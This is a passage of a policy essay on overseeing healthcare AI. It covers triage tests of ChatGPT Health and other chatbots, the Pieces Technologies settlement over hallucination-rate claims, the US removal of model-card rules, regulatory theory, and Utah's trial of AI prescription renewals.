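OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had given misleading reassurance, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Three doctors had decided how urgent each case was on a four-step scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

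ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It was too cautious in 65% of responses to the mildest cases, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

The 52% figure that made headlines is based on 64 responses to only two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the chatbot missed none in 128 responses. Including those responses would lower the error rate to 17%. The study therefore doesn't establish what share of all emergencies ChatGPT Health would miss, but it does show a serious fault with asthma attacks, one of the most common emergencies. The chatbot noted an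 early sign that the patient was not breathing out enough carbon dioxide, then advised waiting.

The researchers found another fault in the banner that directs suicidal users to a crisis line. In a test case about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 runs without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. Across 14 versions of seven such cases, the banner appeared for only four. Normal blood tests don't affect whether a patient needs a crisis line, so this looks like a plain defect that OpenAI could check for itself.

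Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI called the study's design misleading. According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which the chatbot can ask questions, and that only a limited number of people had access. The study's prompts asked the chatbot for one of four letters after a single message. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this format may miss the more hedged advice a real conversation would produce.

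Another group of outsiders, including Enrico Coiera, who had co-written the *Lancet* critique of Babylon, tested that objection. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried the Mount Sinai team's published cases on six other models, since ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. With the original prompts, the models under-triaged the same four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses. When they could answer in their own words, the rate rose to 50%, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest. But all of those "errors" were advice to get care the same day, which had no letter on the scale and was counted as less than an emergency. In an earlier experiment with a differently written asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and advised emergency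 care in all 25 when it could write freely.

OpenAI was therefore right that the format matters, although a freer format does not reliably produce better results. The Australian study did not test ChatGPT Health, so it does not show that the product is safe. The study was possible only because Ramaswamy and colleagues had released their cases and data. Most makers of health chatbots do not release as much.

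Other tests in 2026 gave a wide range of results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test using respiratory questions, included 50 high-risk responses from each of three chatbots.

| Test | Chatbot | Urgent responses | Advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 64 | 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, original prompts | Six other models | 48 | 17% |
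| Respiratory questions | ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Respiratory questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 16% |
| Respiratory questions | Grok 4.1 | 50 | 22% |

The rows use different cases and scoring, so only the last three are fairly comparable. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 missed emergencies. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23, so a user could not have spotted these errors by how sure the chatbot sounded. By contrast, in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' errors were overly cautious. With the standard prompt, the models recognised both emergencies every time but correctly identified only 13% of the cases that people could treat at home.

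All these researchers wrote the patients' messages themselves. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, instead gave invented scenarios to about 1,300 members of the public, some of whom used a chatbot to decide what was wrong and where to go for care. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the scenario directly, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* attributes the drop partly to users who left out information or misread the answer, and partly to models that focused too much on a single term or answered similar symptoms inconsistently. Real conversations may therefore be less safe than tests with tidy descriptions suggest, even though the chatbot can ask questions. OpenAI has records that could settle whether this is true of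 its own product.

### Texas and the hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised hospital patients' conditions and treatment for clinicians. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated under the state's consumer protection law and alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. He announced a settlement in September 2024.

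Ordinary outsiders would have struggled to test that claim. By the 3/n rule of thumb for rare harms, reviewers would have to check 300,000 summaries without finding one severe error, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. They would also need to know what Pieces counted as severe. An attorney general can instead demand to see how the company arrived at its number.

For five years under the settlement, Pieces must define any accuracy figures it advertises and explain how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor support the claims. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Pieces paid no fine, denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately.

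Paxton got enforceable promises from the company, which Watkins never did. But the settlement did not establish the software's true error rate, so the hospitals that used it had reason to doubt the advertised figure but no reliable one to replace it. The legal case also depended on Pieces having made a specific claim. An attorney general would find it much harder to challenge a company that advertised its summaries only as "highly accurate".

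### How long the challenges took and who was exposed

| Product | Time taken | People exposed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Babylon's symptom checker | About four years from Watkins's first warning to public confirmation of the regulator's concerns | Millions of uses, according to Babylon; number of patients unknown |
| Epic's sepsis model | 20 months from the last patient data to publication, then 16 months until news of the overhaul | Patients at hundreds of hospitals; total unknown |
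| ChatGPT Health | 47 days from launch to publication | A small group of early users |
| Pieces's summaries | Start of the investigation not public; settlement in September 2024 | Patients at four or more large Texas hospitals; total unknown |

The ChatGPT Health study was unusually fast. According to NDTV, the team submitted it on 15 January and the journal accepted it on 20 February. But publishing a criticism takes less time than getting a product fixed, so the 47 days are not directly comparable with Epic's three years.

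Sources differ on how many people were using ChatGPT Health. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says that about 40 million people were using it daily. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) gives that figure for health questions to ChatGPT as a whole. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* reports that ChatGPT Health itself had gone only to a small group of early users, and not in Britain or the EU. OpenAI used the limited release to play down the study, but it counts in the study's favour, because faults are best found before most people have the product.

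None of the four challenges produced a count of injured patients, and nobody else was keeping one. The number of people who got bad advice would overstate the harm, because many will have ignored the advice or recovered anyway.

### HealthBench and other tests that companies make

A public benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method that anyone can run. OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, and Arora and colleagues describe it in a paper of the same name. It contains 5,000 health conversations. For each one, doctors wrote criteria that a good final reply should meet, with positive points for useful content and negative points for harmful content. The 262 doctors involved had practised in 60 countries. Another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is:

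points earned ÷ maximum positive points

Suppose a conversation describes a possible heart attack and, under invented criteria, a reply earns 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 7 for explaining the possible causes, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for plain language. A reply that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 15 out of 25, or 60%. OpenAI's best model at the time also averaged 60% on HealthBench. Readers can't tell from the average alone whether a model lost points for wordiness or for missing emergencies. HealthBench also reports separate results for emergency referrals, which are more useful to patients than the overall score.

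OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the test's questions and grading criteria, since competitors and critics can run the test and challenge it. The test can show whether one version of a model does better than the last on the same questions. It is weaker evidence that a product is safe, because OpenAI chose what to measure and uses its own model to grade the answers. A developer could also train a model on the published questions, deliberately or by accident.

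HealthBench also scores a model's written reply, whereas patients use a finished product with other parts, such as the crisis banner in ChatGPT Health. A model could write an excellent reply to a suicidal user while the banner failed to appear, and HealthBench would not detect the failure. Mount Sinai's researchers found the banner failure because they typed their questions into the same website that patients use.

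### Access, gag clauses and incident reports

Outsiders can test a chatbot from home, but to check a sepsis model or an AI scribe that runs inside a hospital, they need a hospital's cooperation or public records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get records of a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that Medicare's managers had sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers without telling the public. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, which means the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. A lawsuit could reveal this only because a public agency ran the pilot, since a private insurer's records would have stayed private.

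Hospital staff who find a fault must also be free to talk about it. Contracts for record software used to contain gag clauses that could stop a hospital from sharing even a screenshot of a dangerous display. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 led to a ban that stops makers of federally certified software from restricting discussion of safety, usability and users' experiences. The ban doesn't cover a chatbot company or an AI scribe supplier whose product is not certified. A hospital that buys from one of these companies has to get any gag clause removed from the contract itself.

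A chatbot company's terms of use may allow it to close outside testers' accounts or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to do either to researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. An honest company would lose little by making this promise. But the promise would not have stopped Babylon from publishing Watkins's records and calling him a troll, so testers also need protection for their data and, in countries where defamation cases are expensive, a way to get weak cases dismissed early.

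Testers could use incident reports to decide where to look. Reports that hospitals send to confidential networks help safety specialists but not outsiders. Outsiders can read public databases, but entries can appear late. The OECD's database draws on news coverage, and its Babylon entry dates from the week of the public row, about three years after Watkins first warned the company. A public report that named the product and version but not the hospital or patient would be more useful, especially if the maker also had to publish how many people used that version.

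### The US disclosure rule and its removal

For almost two years, federal rules have given American hospitals some of the information a tester would want. The HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023, applied to federally certified record software, which more than 96% of US hospitals use, according to National Law Review. If the software came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis model, the software's developer had to give users 31 facts about the tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the deadline as 31 December 2024 and lists facts such as who developed and funded the tool, its purpose, which uses were out of scope and the data used to train and test it. Developers also had to report the tool's performance and manage its risks. People called the resulting disclosure a "model card", and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

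The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed a year later to drop the requirement. The proposal, known as HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final version, released on 26 October 2026, removed only 14, but it still dropped the model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, notes that developers are also no longer required to manage the tools' risks. Both changes take effect on 28 December.

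ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance was burdensome and discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. It expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed several of the final rule's changes without singling out the cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that choose and oversee software, not clinicians on shift.

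Those commenters have the stronger argument. An X-ray machine's safety file is useful even though doctors don't read it before each scan. ONC's reliance on the FDA is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's decision in January to stop enforcing device rules for many risk scores. Some tools will now get neither an FDA review nor a federally required label.

Still, the cards were a modest help to public challenge. Developers had to show them only to the software's users, so an independent researcher might never see one unless a hospital shared it, and each card contained the developer's own account of its tests. The cards were useful because they gave hospitals claims to check. Wong and colleagues' study was damaging because they could compare Michigan's result with Epic's own figures. From 28 December, a hospital that wants to make the same comparison for a new model will have to persuade the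 supplier to put its figures in the contract, and a small hospital has little leverage over a company the size of Epic.

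## When voluntary standards and public challenge can replace formal rules

Voluntary standards and public challenge can replace formal rules when a company would lose more by ignoring a standard than it would spend on following it. Few healthcare AI companies are in that position today. Two works on regulation from the 1990s help explain what would change that.

### Persuasion backed by penalties

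In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite recommended that regulators try persuading companies first and get tougher only if that fails. They pictured this as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, an inspector points out a problem and asks the company to fix it. A company that refuses gets a warning, then a fine, then perhaps a prosecution, and at the narrow top it loses its licence.

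Persuasion works in this scheme because the regulator can also impose penalties, and managers tend to listen to advice from someone who could close the business. Ayres and Braithwaite argued against starting with fines because many managers want to behave well, and a regulator who treats them as crooks teaches them to hide their problems.

A government can also let a whole industry regulate itself while making clear that it will step in if that fails. Under a stricter option, which Ayres and Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own safety rules, a regulator approves them, and the state punishes violations. The FDA's predetermined change control plans come close to this, because the developer writes the plan and the agency holds the developer to the approved version.

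Regulators and companies that deal with each other for years can become too friendly. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted public-interest groups to see what the regulator sees, join its negotiations and take violators to court themselves. People who challenge healthcare AI in public mostly lack these rights. David Watkins could embarrass Babylon, but he couldn't inspect its data or take over the MHRA's case.

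By this theory, the FDA weakened its position in January 2026 when it stopped enforcing device rules for many risk scores, because developers now have less reason to agree if the agency asks for a voluntary validation study.

In *Industry Self-Regulation* (1997), Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees found that self-regulation seldom works well alone. It works better when a company's interests are close to the public's, when people in the industry share a sense of what they owe the public, and when outsiders can see the results and hold companies to account. Much of their evidence came from chemical and nuclear companies, which had been through disasters that frightened their whole industry. Healthcare AI has had no such disaster, so its companies may have a weaker sense of shared danger.

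### When following a standard pays

Suppose a company sells an AI scribe, and a voluntary standard asks it to have clinicians compare a sample of notes with the recordings each month and to publish the errors. If the company cares only about money, it will keep to the standard when:

p × F + r ≥ c

Here c is the yearly cost of complying, p is the chance that someone discovers a breach during the year, F is what the company then loses, and r is the profit from the extra sales that complying brings. The table uses invented numbers, with c set at $300,000.

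| Situation | p | F | r | p × F + r | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | $2 million | $50,000 | $150,000 | No |
| More outside testing | 15% | $2 million | $50,000 | $350,000 | Yes |
| Heavier losses | 5% | $6 million | $50,000 | $350,000 | Yes |
| More buyers demand proof | 5% | $2 million | $250,000 | $350,000 | Yes |
| Smaller changes to all three | 8% | $3 million | $110,000 | $350,000 | Yes |

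Outside testing and incident reports that name the product make it more likely that safety problems will be exposed. Liability increases what a supplier stands to lose if that happens, as does the prospect that hospitals will stop buying or insurers will refuse cover. Certification is worth little to a supplier unless buyers require it.

Because p and F multiply, raising one does little when the other is close to zero. A company that loses nothing when someone exposes its faults has no financial reason to fix them, even if testers find every one. Heavy damages also won't deter a company that expects nobody to look for faults.

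A small company can't lose more than it has. If the scribe supplier is a start-up worth $500,000, F can't exceed that amount. With r at $50,000, compliance would pay only if the chance of catching the start-up were at least 50%. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer with more to lose would have reason to check the start-up before covering it.

The formula leaves out conscience, which matters a good deal in medicine. Penda tested its own tool without anyone forcing it to. But a standard has to work on companies that would rather not follow it, and for them the formula is a fair guide. Complying can also cost more than the testing, because records of a tool's failures may help an injured patient's lawyer. A law that protected honest monitoring records from some uses in court would lower c, though it might also make cases harder for patients to prove.

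### Five conditions

The theory and the formula together suggest five conditions that a voluntary standard must meet if it is to replace a formal rule:

1. **Measurable failure.** People must be able to agree on what counts as an error and count it. Otherwise nobody can prove a breach.
2. **Independent checking.** Someone whose income doesn't depend on a good result must do the counting, or at least repeat some of it.
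3. **Loss for those who fail.** Buyers, insurers, courts or a professional body must make failure expensive.
4. **Coverage of nearly all sellers.** If careless companies stay out and charge less, complying loses sales and r becomes negative.
5. **A believable threat of law.** Companies must expect that the government will act if their own scheme fails.

INPO met most of these conditions. Responsible Care in the 1990s covered the trade association's members but had no independent checks and expelled nobody. The anaesthesia standards worked with little routine checking because injuries were obvious and lawsuits likely, so a strong third condition can partly make up for a weak second one.

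### How the four products score

| Condition | Scan-flagging tool | Sepsis model | AI scribe | Patient chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable failure | Yes | Yes, with effort | Partly | Partly |
| Independent checking | Yes, before sale | At some hospitals | Very little | Yes, for simple tests |
| Loss for those who fail | Yes | Partly | Partly | Very little |
| Coverage of sellers | Yes, by law | Possible | No | No |
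| Believable threat of law | Already law | Weak | Weak | Growing |

The scan-flagging tool scores best mostly because the law already covers it. A radiologist reads the scan anyway, so a department can count what the software missed. Device law requires an outside check before sale and applies to every seller. If governments withdrew that requirement, a cheap untested product could undercut the tested ones. Voluntary accreditation of radiology departments is a useful addition because it covers what happens after the hospital starts using the software.

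Hospitals have most of what they need to hold sepsis models to a voluntary standard. The Michigan study showed that a hospital can measure how many cases a model misses. Most hospitals get their models from the company that supplies their record system, so a standard that a few large suppliers accepted would cover much of the market. The weakness is that suppliers risk little if a model disappoints, because a hospital is unlikely to replace its whole record system over a sepsis model it dislikes. Hospitals could change that by buying together and writing a maximum error rate into the contract, with a refund if the model does worse on their own patients. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson of CHAI asked whether 95% accuracy in a sepsis algorithm is good enough, or 80%, or 70%, and answered, "We don't know." Contracts could not settle that question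 for the public, but each hospital would have to decide what error rate it would accept.

Voluntary standards and public challenge work less well for AI scribes. If the hospital keeps the recording, a reviewer can compare it with the note, but people will disagree about which omissions matter. Many companies sell scribes, and a hospital can change supplier fairly easily, but that will rarely help if nobody traces harm back to a note. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, has begun looking at scribes in hospitals. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, called them a good example of a technology whose safety implications people do not fully understand. An investigation like this could show which errors to count, but someone would still have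 to require suppliers to count them.

Patient chatbots are the easiest systems for the public to challenge, but also the ones for which self-governance is least likely to be enough. Anyone can test one, so p is high for faults that show up in a short conversation. But many people use them for free, without a hospital as intermediary, and someone who stayed at home with a heart attack on a chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was bad. Even if the biggest developers signed a code, a small company could build a symptom checker on another company's model and ignore the code. The case for formal rules is therefore strongest here. They could begin with duties that outsiders cannot impose, such as reporting serious incidents and giving researchers access to de-identified records of real conversations.

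### Utah's trial of AI prescribing

An AI that renews prescriptions by itself is harder to govern than any of the four, because it acts instead of advising. Utah has been trying one since January 2026. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, set up in 2024, can relax rules for an AI product for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can do so only together with the agency that regulates the industry.

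Doctronic, the company in the trial, renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. A patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle or label. The software checks a national network for a newer prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to handle controlled drugs, start a new medicine or change the treatment.

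Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), supervision loosens in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

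Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. That would be a much weaker safeguard than the agreement's, and the state should clarify which is correct before phase two begins. Tanner reports that the trial was still in phase one in November.

In the third phase, a single bad renewal would have only a 5–10% chance of being reviewed by a doctor. Sampling is better at finding repeated faults. If the software made the same mistake for 50 patients, a 5% sample would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. Rare, unrelated mistakes would mostly go undetected unless a pharmacist or patient noticed them.

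Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter on 20 April calling for the immediate suspension of the trial. The board said it had learned of the trial only after launch (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement, since otherwise a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also said the board should have agreed such a letter in a public meeting.

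The officials were right that phase one was cautious, but the board's complaint was about what comes next and the state leaving out the body that knows most about prescribing. The two sides have since formed a joint working group, Fierce Healthcare reports.

Early results look reassuring, with some reservations. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one doctor approved the renewal 97% of the time. The 97% figure overstates how well the software did, because a second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it too cautious in 31% of cases.

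Doctronic's own doctors did these reviews, and the state has rightly started an independent evaluation. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, adds that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, but agreement doesn't establish safety. Even if none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases came to serious harm, by the rule of thumb for rare harms that would only rule out rates of serious harm above about one in 400.

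That limit matters because of the medicines on the list. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers most of them low risk, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). But the list in the agreement also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Poor kidney function can make a usual dose of these drugs dangerous, and a patient may not know their latest test result. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The state's later slides list better record access among the improvements to the trial and mention that one drug has come off the list.

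Nobody yet knows whether Doctronic's software benefits patients. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. Those figures are a reason to run a trial, but they don't show that the software prevents any deaths. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had no robust evidence of benefit. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit by deliberately misusing the system.

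Utah got these safeguards because the law normally forbids AI from renewing prescriptions. Doctronic needed the state's permission, so the state could demand monthly reports, limit which drugs the AI could renew and keep the right to end the agreement at any time. No competitor could gain an advantage by ignoring these terms, since it would be breaking the law. The trial therefore meets the fourth and fifth conditions, but only because of a formal rule that the state has partly lifted. A state would find it much harder to get the same terms from the maker of a symptom chatbot that is already legal.

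### Other states and the pressure to expand

Utah has already approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines, and state officials have asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. Mello warns that approving one narrow use can quickly give AI a much larger role than anyone intended. Doctronic has discussed moving into Arizona and Wyoming, and Pavelle says that Texas and Wyoming have programmes similar to Utah's.

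Federal officials have mostly not interfered. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). Anderson sees state trials as a way to get evidence that the industry lacks, and he considers proving that the tools work a bigger obstacle than policy (Hughes, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, 2026).

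State trials can supply that proof only if states publish comparable results. If ten states each tested a different company on different drugs, and each company's own doctors marked the answers, the states would learn little from one another. States would do better to agree on what to measure before they compete for companies. Otherwise, a state that wants to attract AI firms may offer lighter supervision than its neighbour.

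### Making private standards enforceable

Supporters of co-regulation think industry standards and law can work together. Private bodies have the expertise to write standards and can revise them quickly, while the state can make companies follow them.

A government can turn a voluntary rule into law once the rule has proved workable, as Congress did with trial registration in 2007. A regulator can also recognise a private standard without copying it into law. The FDA keeps a list of technical standards that device makers can cite in their applications in place of some other evidence. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties.

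Courts can give a voluntary standard force even if no legislator or regulator acts. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a young man lost a leg after an Illinois hospital treated his fracture badly. The state's supreme court let the jury consider hospital accreditation standards as evidence of what the hospital should have done. A patient harmed by a neglected sepsis model might use the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance in the same way, though the hospital's lawyers could use the guidance's many qualifications to contest the claim.

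Courts can hold a company liable even when it meets its industry's standard, if that standard is too weak. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tugs had none either, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Courts have usually deferred more to common practice in cases against doctors, so this precedent is probably a greater risk for software companies than for clinicians.

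An opinion piece in City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, proposes a far more ambitious version. Its model is FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Technology companies would design a similar body to oversee themselves, and Congress would give it the power to enforce its rules. FINRA meets several of the five conditions, since brokers who deal with the public generally have to join and it can fine them or bar them from the business.

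The difficulty in healthcare is deciding who would run such a body. Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary attacked CHAI, which had much less power than this. Their worry about large companies would be justified if those companies both wrote the standard and decided who could sell. It would be safer for private experts to define how to count a scribe's errors, several accredited laboratories to count them, and a public regulator to set the maximum error rate. Patients' representatives would need access to the results and the right to complain to a court if the regulator did nothing, much as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

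Of the four products, scribes and sepsis models would gain most from co-regulation. Hospitals can already measure both with some effort, and a limited law could supply the missing incentive, for example by requiring every supplier to publish its results on a shared test but not to get approval before sale.

### Who pays when clinical AI causes harm

Liability determines much of F, and doctors, hospitals and developers are each trying to reduce their own share. The AMA's October framework divides responsibility among all three. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also criticises indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover another's legal losses. If a hospital agrees to cover its scribe supplier's losses, an injured patient may win damages and the supplier may still pay nothing, which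 leaves the party best able to fix the software with the least financial reason to do so.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much about the tool is outside their control. This fairly describes the position of a doctor who signs dozens of AI-drafted notes a day. In *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, makes the related criticism that a "human in the loop" can remain responsible in name for a decision the system has already made in practice.

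Some doctors want more than a fair division of liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that they are asking for legal protection as AI makes it less clear what counts as negligence. A shield would make sense for a doctor who used a tested tool as instructed and had no reason to doubt it. But if the law protected doctors without making anyone else responsible, it would leave patients uncompensated and lower F for everyone. Legislators could avoid this by shifting the doctor's liability to the developer or hospital.

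In its agreement with Doctronic, Utah promised not to take certain disciplinary action against a doctor who is only the named prescriber for an AI renewal and never deals with the patient. Patients keep every legal remedy they had before. But Mello told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether the company will carry the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally would, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, and according to the state's slides, new terms and conditions clarify liability. Insurance is an improvement if it covers the kinds of mistakes the software makes.

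Lawsuits are also slow, and they work best for injuries that are large and easy to trace. They could support a standard for AI prescribing, since pharmacy records show who authorised each prescription. They will do much less about an AI scribe that leaves out an allergy or a chatbot that tells someone to wait until morning to get care.

### The threat of federal law after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), considers strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

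That makes the fifth condition easier to meet, but less than the result might suggest. Voters' concerns included jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so a new law might cover some patient chatbots but not sepsis models. Trump's own health officials have been removing requirements for health software. Hearings could have an effect sooner than laws, because a committee can demand documents that an outside tester would never see.

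State laws remain the more immediate threat. Tanner reports that legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July. Anderson expects hospitals to face a patchwork of rules for the next year or two and fears that companies will decide small states are not worth the trouble. Companies that dislike the patchwork have a reason to accept a national standard, perhaps even a fairly demanding one, if it replaces the state rules. But patients in states with strong laws could then lose protection.

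### Whether voluntary codes delay the law

The most serious objection to early voluntary standards is that they may persuade legislators not to act, even if companies barely change what they do. Law professor Aram Gavoor, quoted in the City Journal piece, writes that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention".

Experiments support the objection. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This is awkward for anyone designing a voluntary standard, because wide coverage also makes a standard work better. However, the experiments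 measured what people said they wanted, and legislators also respond to scandals, lobbying and elections.

Voluntary standards may weaken or delay formal rules in some cases, but not in others. American cigarette companies adopted an advertising code in 1964, while the Federal Trade Commission was preparing to require health warnings. In 1965 Congress passed a law that put a mild warning on packets and barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements for several years. The industry also lobbied hard, so the code may have had little effect on the law. The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in the United States shortly before 1990, but Congress still ordered new rules on chemical accidents that year. The medical journals' rule on trial registration probably made a law easier to pass, because companies had already learned to comply.

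John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that companies sometimes cut pollution to avoid regulation, and that the public can gain if they cut it enough, even when this prevents a law from passing. They found that toxic releases fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups. If companies there were responding to the threat of regulation, the threat did some good without a new law, but local campaigners may also have pressed them directly.

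The danger is greatest when a code has many members and publishes no results, because the industry then appears to legislators to have solved the problem and nobody can show otherwise. The risk is high for an industry-wide promise of "responsible AI" and low for a hospital that tests its own sepsis model. Companies that want others to trust such a promise could publish their error rates from the start and give the code an expiry date, after which a legislature would decide whether to adopt, strengthen or replace it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has a similar time limit. It lasts 12 months, can be extended once by up to another 12, and requires the company to report any harm to patients within 30 days of the agreement's end.
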